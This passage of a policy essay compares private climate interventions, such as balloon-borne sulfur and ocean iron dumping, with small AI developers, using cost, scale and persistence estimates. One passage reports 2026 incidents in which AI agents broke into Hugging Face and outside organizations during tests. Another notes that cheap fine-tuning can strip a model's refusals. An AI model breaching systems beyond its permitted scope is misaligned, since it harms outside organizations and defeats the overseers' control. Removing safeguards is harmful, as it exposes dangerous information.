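# What private climate interventions suggest about governing small AI developers

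## The private actors being compared

A private climate actor is a company or person who attempts a climate intervention without a government's mandate. There have been only a few. Since 2007, two ventures have set out to fertilize patches of the Pacific with iron, a two-man company has launched balloons filled with sulfur dioxide, and a much better funded firm has worked on a reflective particle that it hopes to sell to governments.

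Laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly impose duties on developers above a certain size, usually measured by the amount of computing used in training. A small AI developer is a company, group or person that trains, fine-tunes or releases a model and falls below those size thresholds. People who write or evaluate rules for small developers might reasonably look to the climate cases, which are among the few in which private actors have sought a planetary effect on a small budget. How much guidance these cases give depends on how similar the two groups are.

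### Dimming sunlight and feeding plankton

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight away from Earth to cool it. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), puts reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, a layer that begins several miles up. The idea comes from volcanoes. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, sulfur dioxide spread through the stratosphere and turned into fine particles, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius the following year, as NPR's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* recounts. The particles fall out within months to a few years, so lasting cooling would require releasing more of them for decades. Greenhouse gases would keep accumulating unless emissions also fell, and if the releases then stopped abruptly, the warming they had masked would follow quickly,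 which researchers call termination shock. Researchers also worry about weaker summer monsoons and damage to the ozone layer.

Ocean iron fertilization aims to remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than reduce sunlight. In large parts of the ocean, plankton have most of the nutrients they need but too little iron. Adding iron makes them bloom and take up carbon dioxide from the surface water, which then absorbs more from the air. The carbon stays out of the atmosphere only if enough of the dead plankton sink into deep water before other organisms eat them and breathe the carbon back out. This sinking is hard to verify, which is a problem for anyone selling carbon credits based on it.

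### Four private ventures and a university experiment

Planktos, a Californian company led by the entrepreneur Russ George, announced in 2007 that it would spread up to about 100 tons of iron dust over the Pacific west of the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for doing so. It never released the iron.

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a venture backed by the village of Old Massett in the Haida Gwaii islands of British Columbia, put roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific some 200 nautical miles west of the islands. It hoped to feed salmon and earn carbon credits. George was involved in this project too.

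Make Sunsets consists of Luke Iseman, who founded it in 2022, and Andrew Song. They launch weather balloons filled with helium and sulfur dioxide, which burst in the stratosphere, and sell "cooling credits" for the gas released. They launched first in Mexico and later in California. Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, reports the company's own count of 213 balloons and 207,007 credits. Each credit represents one gram of sulfur dioxide, so the total is about 207 kilograms.

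Nuclear physicists Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector and particle physicist Eli Waxman founded Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, in 2023. By late 2025 it had raised $60 million on top of an earlier $15 million. The company is developing a non-sulfate particle and says that it will sell only to governments and that only governments should decide on deployment. Accounts of its testing differ. Yedvab told NPR in 2024 that the company was doing small outdoor tests "only to the extent required", but Marcus later reported that it was testing only in an indoor laboratory. In February 2026, LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reported that Yedvab had ruled out outdoor testing for the time being.

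Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is a useful contrast because its scientists wanted to take measurements and had nothing to sell. They planned to release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate dust from a balloon and fly instruments through the plume. A first flight in Sweden would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust, but they called it off in 2021 after the Indigenous Saami people and others objected.

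The most cautious and most closely watched of the five projects released nothing, while Make Sunsets, which is two men with a recreational vehicle, has launched more than two hundred balloons. The company employs no scientists, though Iseman told NPR that he would hire some if it grew.

### Training, fine-tuning and releasing a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). To train the model, the developer starts with random values, feeds in text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model predicts well enough to answer questions and write programs. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Each of these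 operations is a FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the usual measure of training compute. A legislator who wants a simple size test can set a compute threshold, which is a total at which legal duties begin.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a finished model. The fine-tuner trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, sometimes only a few hundred, until its behavior changes. The model might gain a specialty, take on a different tone, or lose the refusals its original developer trained into it. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If one layer holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, the fine-tuner can train two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together the thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many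 as the layer.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and answer queries, which lets it watch for misuse and cut users off. Or it can publish open weights, usually by uploading them to a host, a platform that stores model weights and distributes them to the public. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. Copies already downloaded remain even if the host later deletes the file.

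Small developers fall into roughly three groups. Small laboratories train their own models from random values, which takes engineering skill and a lot of rented or donated hardware. People who fine-tune open weights start with a model that somebody else has trained and paid for. People who publish models may have trained nothing themselves, since some only compress another person's model to run on a laptop, merge two models, or repost a file that is no longer available elsewhere.

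All of these roles appear in one chain of events from 2021 and 2022. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, used donated computing time to train a model called GPT-J, then published its weights. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and uploaded the result to the model-hosting site Hugging Face. GPT-J is far smaller than the open models of 2026, but people still divide the work this way. This matters for rule-making because the person who takes the last step and releases the harmful version may have the least money and expertise of anyone involved.

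### Why one actor might be enough

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country prefers that others do it, and the world cuts too little. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that solar geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem. It is so much cheaper than cutting emissions that one country afraid of climate change could do it alone and impose the result on everyone else, so the world may get too much of it. A free driver is an actor who can impose an effect on everyone because acting alone is cheap.

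Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of geoengineering. In his model, each country suffers a loss if there is more or less geoengineering than it wants, and too much may hurt more than too little. He showed that if raising the level requires a suitably large supermajority, the vote produces the level that is best for the countries as a whole. Because the intervention costs so little, countries don't have to negotiate over who pays, the issue on which emissions agreements fail. He said the model was exploratory and rested on strong assumptions. It also assumes that the free driver is a state, and a vote among governments would not obviously restrain a small company.

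Private free drivers seem possible but unlikely. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) imagined individuals and campaign groups doing SAI with great numbers of small balloons, perhaps with a state quietly tolerating or sponsoring them. They judged this technically possible and economically feasible, and thought states might find it prohibitively costly to control, but they considered it unlikely. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare*, the political scientist David Victor agreed that wider access makes governance harder but doubted the balloon scenario. He expected new laws to stop most people in North America and Europe, and thought state-backed efforts were the realistic risk elsewhere. Make Sunsets intends to act as a free driver, but its releases are far too small to have a measurable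 effect on the climate.

A free driver might be a country that knows its cooling program harms others and goes ahead anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) covers a different case, in which everyone means well and the trouble comes from error. In one of its opening examples, twenty technologically advanced nations each decide whether to release sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and releases them, which lowers the temperature for all twenty.

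Their model runs as follows. An initiative has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Suppose V is in fact negative, so that nobody should act, and let p be the probability that any one actor errs far enough to think otherwise. All N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

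P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. To lower the group's risk to 5 percent, each actor's chance of error would have to fall to about a quarter of one percent. If 10,000 people could each publish a dangerous file, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one would publish it would be above 99 percent. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it is taken, so it is taken too often.

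Nobody in the model is greedy, and the errors are symmetrical rather than biased. The average estimate may be excellent, but it has no influence on what happens. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a well-meaning actor should set a higher bar for acting when more people are in a position to act. In one version of the model, with estimates and errors measured in standard deviations, two actors do best if they go ahead only when the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and four actors only when it exceeds 1. The paper generalizes this into a "principle of conformity", which actors can follow by pooling their evidence, discounting their own opinion or deferring to the group. An actor can only apply the principle if she notices that she is in such a situation and cares. Iseman told NPR, "I have an obligation to do what I can to cool the planet". He sounds much like the optimist in the model, but he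 also sells credits.

The formula's results for real people depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that actors err independently. Actors who read the same papers and share the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors matched perfectly, 20 actors would be no more dangerous than one. The second is that a single actor can bring about the whole effect. This is false for balloons at anything like the present scale, but it looks much more plausible for published model weights, because one upload can supply everybody.

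*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that this is a curse. The essay argues that much of what people now recognize as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. It also notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a 2013 draft that, under their principle, Galileo perhaps should have obeyed the Church. This is a fair criticism of conformity as a general rule, but a weaker objection to the formula, which concerns only initiatives whose true value is negative. A regulator, however, has no ready way to tell which initiatives those are. Bostrom and colleagues also say that the logic works in reverse, so that good projects are stopped too often when any one of many parties can block them. Supporters of SCoPEx might well feel that this is what happened to them.

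### Earlier comparisons of AI and geoengineering

Writers looking for a precedent for AI often turn to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys their work and lists the other models that scholars borrow from, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. Nearly all of these are arrangements among states. The nuclear comparison is also weakest for small developers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but concedes that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas models spread cheaply once someone has released the weights. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that the ability to develop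 AI spreads quickly to small actors whom the state can hardly see. It concludes that for now governments should aim to govern only the frontier, which would leave the position of small developers largely unchanged.

Geoengineering looks like a closer match. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for the research group AI Impacts, examines why nobody has cooled the planet when the benefits might be a thousand times the direct cost. Heninger attributed this to opposition at the research stage. Until 2006, scientists observed a taboo on publishing about the subject. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke it, the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009, but most climate scientists remained opposed, funders followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Without experiments, nobody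 could show that the risks were small, and large countries would not proceed without that evidence. Heninger took this as a sign that human-level AI might also be feasible yet remain unbuilt. He noted that both fields offer very large potential benefits relative to cost, allow a single actor to cause global consequences, and have unclear or missing governance.

Heninger's case study is careful, but it leaves out the small private actors that matter here. He considered global organizations, large countries, coastal cities and oil companies, but not startups or individuals, although Make Sunsets had begun launching balloons the year before he published. The taboo among scientists works through grants and advisory committees, so it restrains people who need them. The two men behind Make Sunsets needed neither, and they released sulfur dioxide. On the AI side, Heninger was likewise thinking of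 projects expensive enough to limit the number of contenders, which excludes anyone fine-tuning a downloaded model.

His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, was more cautious about applying lessons from other technologies to AI. He expected social norms to matter for AI as they had for geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But he doubted that a taboo could take hold in a field where so many people had already staked their careers, and he noted that a data center training a model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. He added that most earlier technologies carried risks that grew with the amount built, so a rule obeyed nine times in ten removed most of the danger. That rate of compliance would not be enough if a single powerful AI system could pose a global risk.

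Peterson and Nicholson (2026) make the comparison in the other direction. In *When Governance Lags*, they chose AI, gene editing and carbon dioxide removal as technologies from which people concerned with solar geoengineering might learn. They intend such analogies for orientation and do not expect one field to repeat the history of another.

### What would make the climate record informative

Using one case even just for orientation in another requires some reason to think the two are alike in the ways that matter. *Improving Risk Governance Strategies via Learning* (Grieger et al.) compares solar geoengineering with gene drives (genetic alterations that spread through a wild population) on how people deploy them, how far they spread, how reversible they are and how well anyone can monitor them. For rules aimed at private actors, the comparison depends on whether the people are similar,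 whether their acts have similar reach, and whether officials have similar means of controlling them.

Some private climate ventures resemble small AI developers fairly closely. Make Sunsets has two staff, little money and a sincere belief in its work, like many hobbyist model publishers. Stardust, which has investors and physicists, is closer to a small AI laboratory. But there have been only a handful of such climate ventures in nearly twenty years, and far more people can fine-tune a model. A rule that works for four companies may not work for thousands of people, as the formula shows.

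The two groups are less clearly alike in reach. A balloon's effect depends on how much gas it carries and fades as the particles fall, so Iseman must keep buying sulfur dioxide and launching balloons if he wants any effect to last. A published model costs its author nothing further, and strangers can copy and improve it for years after the author has lost interest. Lessons drawn from balloon launches could therefore make small AI developers look easier to stop than they are. The comparison could also overstate the developers' reach, because a balloon's gas at least gets to the stratosphere, while many published models are never used.

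Officials' control over either group depends largely on whether its members need something an official can see or refuse. Korzekwa expected lessons from nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful AI requires large facilities and easily tracked equipment than if people can build it with common materials. Small climate actors leave some trace even when they work from a parking lot. Iseman, for example, calls the Federal Aviation Administration before each launch and files a yearly report with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home generally has no equivalent agency to notify.

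## Measuring what a small actor can do

An official who learns of a balloon launch or a model upload still has to decide whether it matters. Some of these acts express a conviction or bring in a few customers but have no wider effect. Others harm people who never agreed to them. The actor's ambitions are a poor guide to an act's effects, since Iseman sincerely means to cool the planet and has not measurably done so.

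Scale and persistence are useful measures of what a small actor can do. Scale is the size of the effect an actor can produce with the money, skill and equipment available, compared with the smallest effect that would matter to anyone else. Persistence is how long the effect lasts once the actor stops. A regulator can usually ignore a tiny effect that fades within a year, but one that never fades is harder to dismiss because other people can add to it.

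### A billion balloons a year

One reported Make Sunsets balloon carried 1,715 grams of sulfur dioxide. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, put the amount needed to cool the planet by 1°C at between 1 and 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year. A sulfur atom weighs about as much as two oxygen atoms, so one gram of sulfur makes two grams of sulfur dioxide, and the low end of the range comes to 2 million tonnes of gas. The number of balloons is therefore

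2,000,000,000,000 g ÷ 1,715 g ≈ 1.2 billion a year,

or about 37 every second, day and night. The high end would take ten times as many.

By its own count, Make Sunsets has released about 207 kilograms of sulfur dioxide in total, roughly one ten-millionth of the low-end figure for a single year's supply. Mount Pinatubo provides a check that doesn't depend on any deployment plan. Its eruption cooled the planet by half a degree with about 20 million tons of the gas, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on geoengineering and asset prices. If cooling is proportional to the gas released, which is only roughly true, all of the company's balloons together would have cooled the planet by about five billionths of a degree. Even that figure assumes that all the gas reached the stratosphere at once.

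Make Sunsets' finances are on a similar scale. The company reported $527,318 in cash on December 1, 2026, and November revenue of $10,328 against spending of $24,904, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). These figures are unaudited. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports a 2018 estimate by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner that a program using high-altitude aircraft would cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, with 4,000 flights in its first year. At that rate, the company's cash would cover about two hours. Song moved into an advisory role in February, so one founder now runs the company day to day.

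Other estimates are higher, partly because they assume larger programs. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) put the cost of lifting a million tonnes of material a year, by aircraft, guns or rockets, at $10 billion to $30 billion. Horton and colleagues give a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year for a large deployment, and add that the largest corporations and wealthiest individuals might be able to pay it. If money were the only obstacle, a determined billionaire could be a free driver.

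### From ten capable states to two

Horton and colleagues argue that other obstacles would stop the billionaire. They examine a deliberately extreme program that would start soon, run without interruption and leave the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. That is about half a degree of cooling per decade, more than twice the current rate of warming. They don't consider the program sensible, but they treat it as the limit of what is politically realistic because some influential commentators have proposed something close to it. They then ask who could carry it out without substantial help and against strong opposition.

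The sulfur has to go well above the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. For global coverage, it has to go up in the tropics and subtropics, where that boundary is highest. Engineers have considered balloons, rockets and tethered hoses, but a rough consensus now favors specially designed aircraft because they would be cheaper and more practical. No existing aircraft can carry a heavy load and keep its engines running in such thin air, and the program would need somewhere between just under a hundred and several hundred that can.

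Only a few companies could design the airframes and engines. These companies depend heavily on government customers, so Horton and colleagues judge them extremely unlikely to take on the work without at least tacit support from their own governments. This excludes private actors, including rich ones, and leaves the ten states where the companies are based: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The need for runways at the right latitudes barely shortens the list, because six of the ten already have access to them and the others could plausibly get it.

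Finally, Horton and colleagues think that only the United States and China could deploy against strong opposition, because every other state is too vulnerable to outside pressure. Suppose India began a program over the joint objections of those two countries. China could cut off the active ingredients that Indian drug manufacturers rely on, with little harm to itself. The two superpowers could also exploit the Indian military's dependence on Russian parts and launch cyberattacks on the country's digital infrastructure.

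The reduction from ten states to two is less well supported than the earlier steps. Horton and colleagues test it against Cold War episodes, including the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric nuclear tests. France and China refused to join, and both eventually stopped testing above ground, which the authors count in favor of their view. But France announced its change of policy only in 1974, and China stopped only in 1980. A government that defied the superpowers for eleven or seventeen years could do a good deal of cooling. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that a government might try this because sanctions may not deter one facing millions of deaths from heat or flooding. It also calls deployment cheap and easy enough for a single country, which is hard to reconcile with the need for a fleet of aircraft that nobody has built.

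This disagreement is about governments. The evidence on private actors more consistently suggests that their influence would be limited. SRM360, an information site on solar geoengineering, accepts that rich individuals could carry out small deployments but expects these to have little effect on the climate. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from the Salata Institute, Harvard's climate research institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes the technology as not yet available for large-scale use.

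A less ambitious program could use modified versions of existing aircraft near the poles, where the stratosphere begins at a lower altitude, SRM360 notes. The initial cost would be lower, but each tonne released would produce less cooling. This weakens the argument based on the lack of suitable aircraft, though a startup still couldn't afford the program. In a talk covered by Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith estimated that adding the South Pole to a polar program would require about $15 billion up front, including new airports in Chile and Argentina. He concluded that only the largest economies could afford it.

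### Could a crowd do it with balloons?

Reynolds and Wagner describe a scenario in which many people launch small balloons. It needs no aircraft, and Horton and colleagues do not really refute it. The consensus in favor of aircraft assumes that the deployer wants the cheapest practical method, but activists who expect governments to stop them might accept a much worse method that is harder to shut down. Wagner could therefore help estimate the cost of the aircraft program and also co-write the balloon scenario without contradicting himself.

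Even a little cooling would still take activists a very large number of balloons. At the low end, 1°C would take about 3.2 million people, each launching one balloon of 1,715 grams every day of the year. Assuming again that cooling is proportional to the gas released, a tenth of a degree would take about 120 million balloons a year. A hundredth of a degree would take some 12 million, or about 32,000 a day, and would be far too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Bigger balloons would reduce the count, but each would need more gas and more lifting equipment.

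The scenario may well be technically possible, as Reynolds and Wagner say, but it requires a mass movement or a sponsor with a state's resources. No small group could manage it, including a company with one full-time founder.

Reynolds and Wagner thought decentralized geoengineering could also disrupt international politics, which the arithmetic doesn't measure. A government may react to a foreign balloon long before there is any measurable change in temperature, so a launch with no physical effect can still have political consequences. A rule-maker might reasonably want to prevent those too, but should then give them as the reason for the rule, rather than the climate damage from a few hundred kilograms of gas.

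### What it costs to train a model and to change one

AI has no unit as convenient as the tonne of sulfur. The closest is training compute, which is good enough for estimating costs but doesn't measure what a model can do.

A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the fragment of a word that a language model predicts: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Written out,

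training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP, a figure from a 2021 source. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the two assumptions give these estimates.

| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each | 9 × 10^16 | $1 |
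| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | $18 |
| Train from random values on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 | $27 million |

At the same price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $100 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk.

These costs cover only computing time, not salaries, data or failed attempts, and a real fine-tuner would probably waste some hardware time too. But hardware has improved. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, which would divide every price by about five over five years. The ratio between the costs doesn't depend on the price of hardware. Training this model from random values takes 1.5 million times as much computing as fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens.

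Training the most capable models has become steadily less affordable for anyone with a fixed budget. Compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, according to the figures that Gundlach and colleagues use. Spending grew more slowly, by a factor of about 3.6 a year, because hardware became cheaper. They estimate that training GPT-2, one of the leading language models of 2019, cost $25,000 to $50,000, which a keen hobbyist might have been able to afford. Seven more years of growth in spending at the same rate would bring the cost of a leading run to between $185 million and $370 million in 2026. This range is an extrapolation and doesn't come from any company's accounts, but it gives a fair idea of why small laboratories no longer train frontier models.

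Open weights let small developers start from someone else's model. If they could use only models they trained themselves, the climate precedent would fit quite well. A few people would have great ambitions and nowhere near enough money, and a regulator could mostly leave them alone.

### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

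These figures measure how long small developers have to wait for a free copy of a model close to the frontier, not how far they lag behind large developers. The strongest open models come from well-funded companies that choose to publish their weights. Small developers have no part in that decision, and if the companies stopped publishing, the wait would begin to lengthen at once.

The lag of several months between the best closed models and downloadable ones is also useful to regulators, because tests of today's closed models give them some advance notice of what anyone will later be able to download. Regulators have no similar notice in the climate cases, because no state is running a stratospheric program that would show what private companies could do half a year later.

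Besides a model's weights, a small developer needs a machine that can run them. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, too much for almost any home graphics card. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, can reduce that to about 15 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and a good gaming computer or laptop can hold that. The largest open models are many times bigger, so the practical question for a hobbyist is how capable a small model can be.

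*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measures how the size of models that beat a given test score has changed. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected results for more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science questions and following instructions. For a given date and average score, Puri took the models that beat the score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, though the paper's abstract gives the decline as more than tenfold.

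This rate is striking but needs some qualification. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent, so 35 percent was middling even then, and the result describes how quickly ordinary ability becomes portable. The newest Meta models in the comparison are from the Llama 3.3 release of late 2024, which suggests that much of the decline happened well before the paper appeared. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. Still, there is little doubt about the general direction, and Puri found a similar pattern when looking at each test separately.

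To find out what someone could do with models of this size, Puri then took documented cases of online disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, broke each into the text, audio and pictures it required, and measured how much computing it would take to generate them. A single older data-center chip or a high-end Apple computer could handle most of the range of estimates. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

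Puri says that nobody has fully established whether models below 30 billion parameters would do the work well enough, though there is some evidence that they would. Puri cites an experiment in which an open model with only 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. In other experiments Puri cites, people could identify fake images and voices from small models only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

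These campaigns differ from the balloon launches because fraud can do harm at any scale. Even a thousand balloons harm nobody measurably, since the atmosphere mixes the gas and any damage or benefit appears only at enormous totals. A scammer using one cloned voice can empty a pensioner's bank account. A regulator therefore can't dismiss small AI developers by comparing their output with what it would take to cause a catastrophe, although that comparison still helps in deciding whether a rule meant to prevent catastrophes should apply to them.

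### Will the gap close?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will catch up even if large companies keep spending more. They start from an empirical law relating training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With compute C in FLOP, the law is

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. As a model approaches it, each further tenfold increase in compute buys a smaller improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, with a leader who begins at the same level and increases spending by a factor of 3.57 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). The poorer developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by about 14. After t years,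 the difference in loss is

0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The leader's advantage grows to about 0.20 over a little more than three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years as the leader nears the floor. On these assumptions, the richest company in the world eventually spends vast sums on a very small advantage in predicting text.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge several things that might stop this from happening. A small difference in loss may still matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step task about 36 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it only about 12 percent of the time. In their calculations, the large developer's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps increases. Their law also describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human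 text. They are unsure that it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, which is how developers increasingly train them.

Their data are mixed as well. Among models sold for between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the gap to the best model has narrowed quickly, so a user with little money can now *run* something fairly close to the best. The evidence on training is inconclusive. Using parameter count as a rough stand-in for training cost, they found that the gap was constant or possibly widening. For a rule-maker, this supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, which is that small developers are getting access to better models much faster than they are gaining the ability to make them.

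The best-known AI break-ins of 2026 also came from leading AI companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities, and the evaluation group METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies were running their own models on a great deal of hardware. A hobbyist with the same weights would still have to pay for the computing to run hundreds of agents at once. These cases weigh against concluding from balloon launches that the smallest actors are the most dangerous.

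The break-ins show that the danger appeared first in large laboratories, where rules on frontier developers can address it. They don't show that small developers will remain harmless. If the UK institute's estimate of the lag between closed and open models holds, open models would acquire a cyber skill that the best closed models had in July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. The order is reversed in geoengineering, where the small company has released its sulfur and the states that could cool the planet have not begun.

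### What remains after the actor stops

*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* assumes that particles stay in the stratosphere for about a year on average. If a constant fraction of what remains falls out per unit of time, the share still aloft after t years is e^(−t), which is 37 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and less than 1 percent after five. An actor who releases a fixed amount each year can therefore keep no more than about one year's supply in the stratosphere, however long the launches continue.

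A regulator can therefore safely stop a small company like Make Sunsets without any cleanup, because the effects of its balloons soon disappear on their own. Mistakenly letting the company operate for a year would do very little harm. Stopping could be dangerous only for a large program, because of termination shock, and a program that large would almost certainly be run by a state.

A copy of published model weights made in 2026 will work just as well in 2036 on any machine that can run it, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model in minutes, so how long a model stays available depends far more on how it is released than on the size of its developer.

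DeepNude, an application that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, is an early example of what a small actor can do. It used a small model that ran on ordinary hardware. Its creator withdrew it in 2019, within days of the first press reports, but this made little difference. Puri notes that cloned versions still exist and still contribute to sexual extortion.

A model file can remain available after it stops mattering. Models improve so fast that few people will want today's small ones in three years, and the harm someone can do with an old model may shrink as banks and email providers get better at defending against it. How much the danger fades depends on the capability. A model that writes convincing scam emails loses its value once everyone has a better one, while a model that could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen would be as hazardous in ten years as it was at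 release, because the pathogen would not have changed. The second kind of model deserves a regulator's limited time before release, even if its developer is tiny and nobody has downloaded it yet.

Errors also have different consequences in the two fields. A government can wait to see whether a balloon company grows, then stop it and lose almost nothing, but if it waits to see whether a published model becomes popular, it may be too late to act because many people will already have copies.

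### Starting from someone else's spending

Make Sunsets has done one thing that resembles an open release. It announced that anyone may use its patented method without paying royalties, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a briefing by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. But the free license removes only the legal barrier to copying the method. Anyone who uses it still has to buy balloons, helium and sulfur dioxide and do all the physical work, and their first balloon will cool the planet no more than Iseman's did.

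Someone who downloads a model gets the results of its training without having to repeat the work. In the example above, the base model cost about $27 million in computing to train, and the fine-tuner changed its behavior for $18. She did not need to know how the original developer had prepared 15 trillion tokens of text or kept thousands of chips running together. Kilcher was in the same position when he fine-tuned GPT-J.

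No private climate actor has inherited anything like this. The equivalent would be a government building the fleet of high-altitude aircraft that Horton and colleagues describe, filling the tanks, and letting anyone in the world copy a plane for free. Their list of ten capable states would then be useless, because it is short due to the difficulty of building the aircraft. The estimates of what a billionaire could afford would also be useless.

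The climate precedent fails as a guide to scale when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. A climate regulator can judge what a private company can do fairly well from the company's resources, because cash, staff and equipment limit how much material it can put into the sky. The same approach works for a small laboratory that trains from random values, because its budget limits what its model can learn. But it greatly underestimates what a fine-tuner can do. A regulator can tell almost nothing about her model's abilities from her budget, because they depend mainly on the best weights she can download and run, which change every few months without her spending anything.

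Her own contribution may be very small or very important. An official could estimate it by running the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to write in the style of a favorite novelist adds little that should concern a regulator. But spending the same $18 to remove its refusals may make all the dangerous information it already contained available to anyone who asks, even without adding any new facts.

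## Finding out that someone has acted

Officials can test a fine-tuned model or assess a balloon launch only after they hear about it. In the climate cases, the news came from the actors themselves, campaigners and leaked documents, never from an official instrument.

### How the climate ventures came to light

Planktos was open about its plans because it wanted customers for its carbon credits. ETC Group's *Informational Backgrounder on the 2012 Haida Gwaii Iron Dump* (2013) says the group blew the whistle on the company in 2007, while its ship was heading down the Potomac. The group was probably more useful afterward, when it worked with allies in Ecuador, the United States, Europe and New Zealand to track the ship from Florida to Bermuda, Spain and the Canary Islands, until the company ran out of money.

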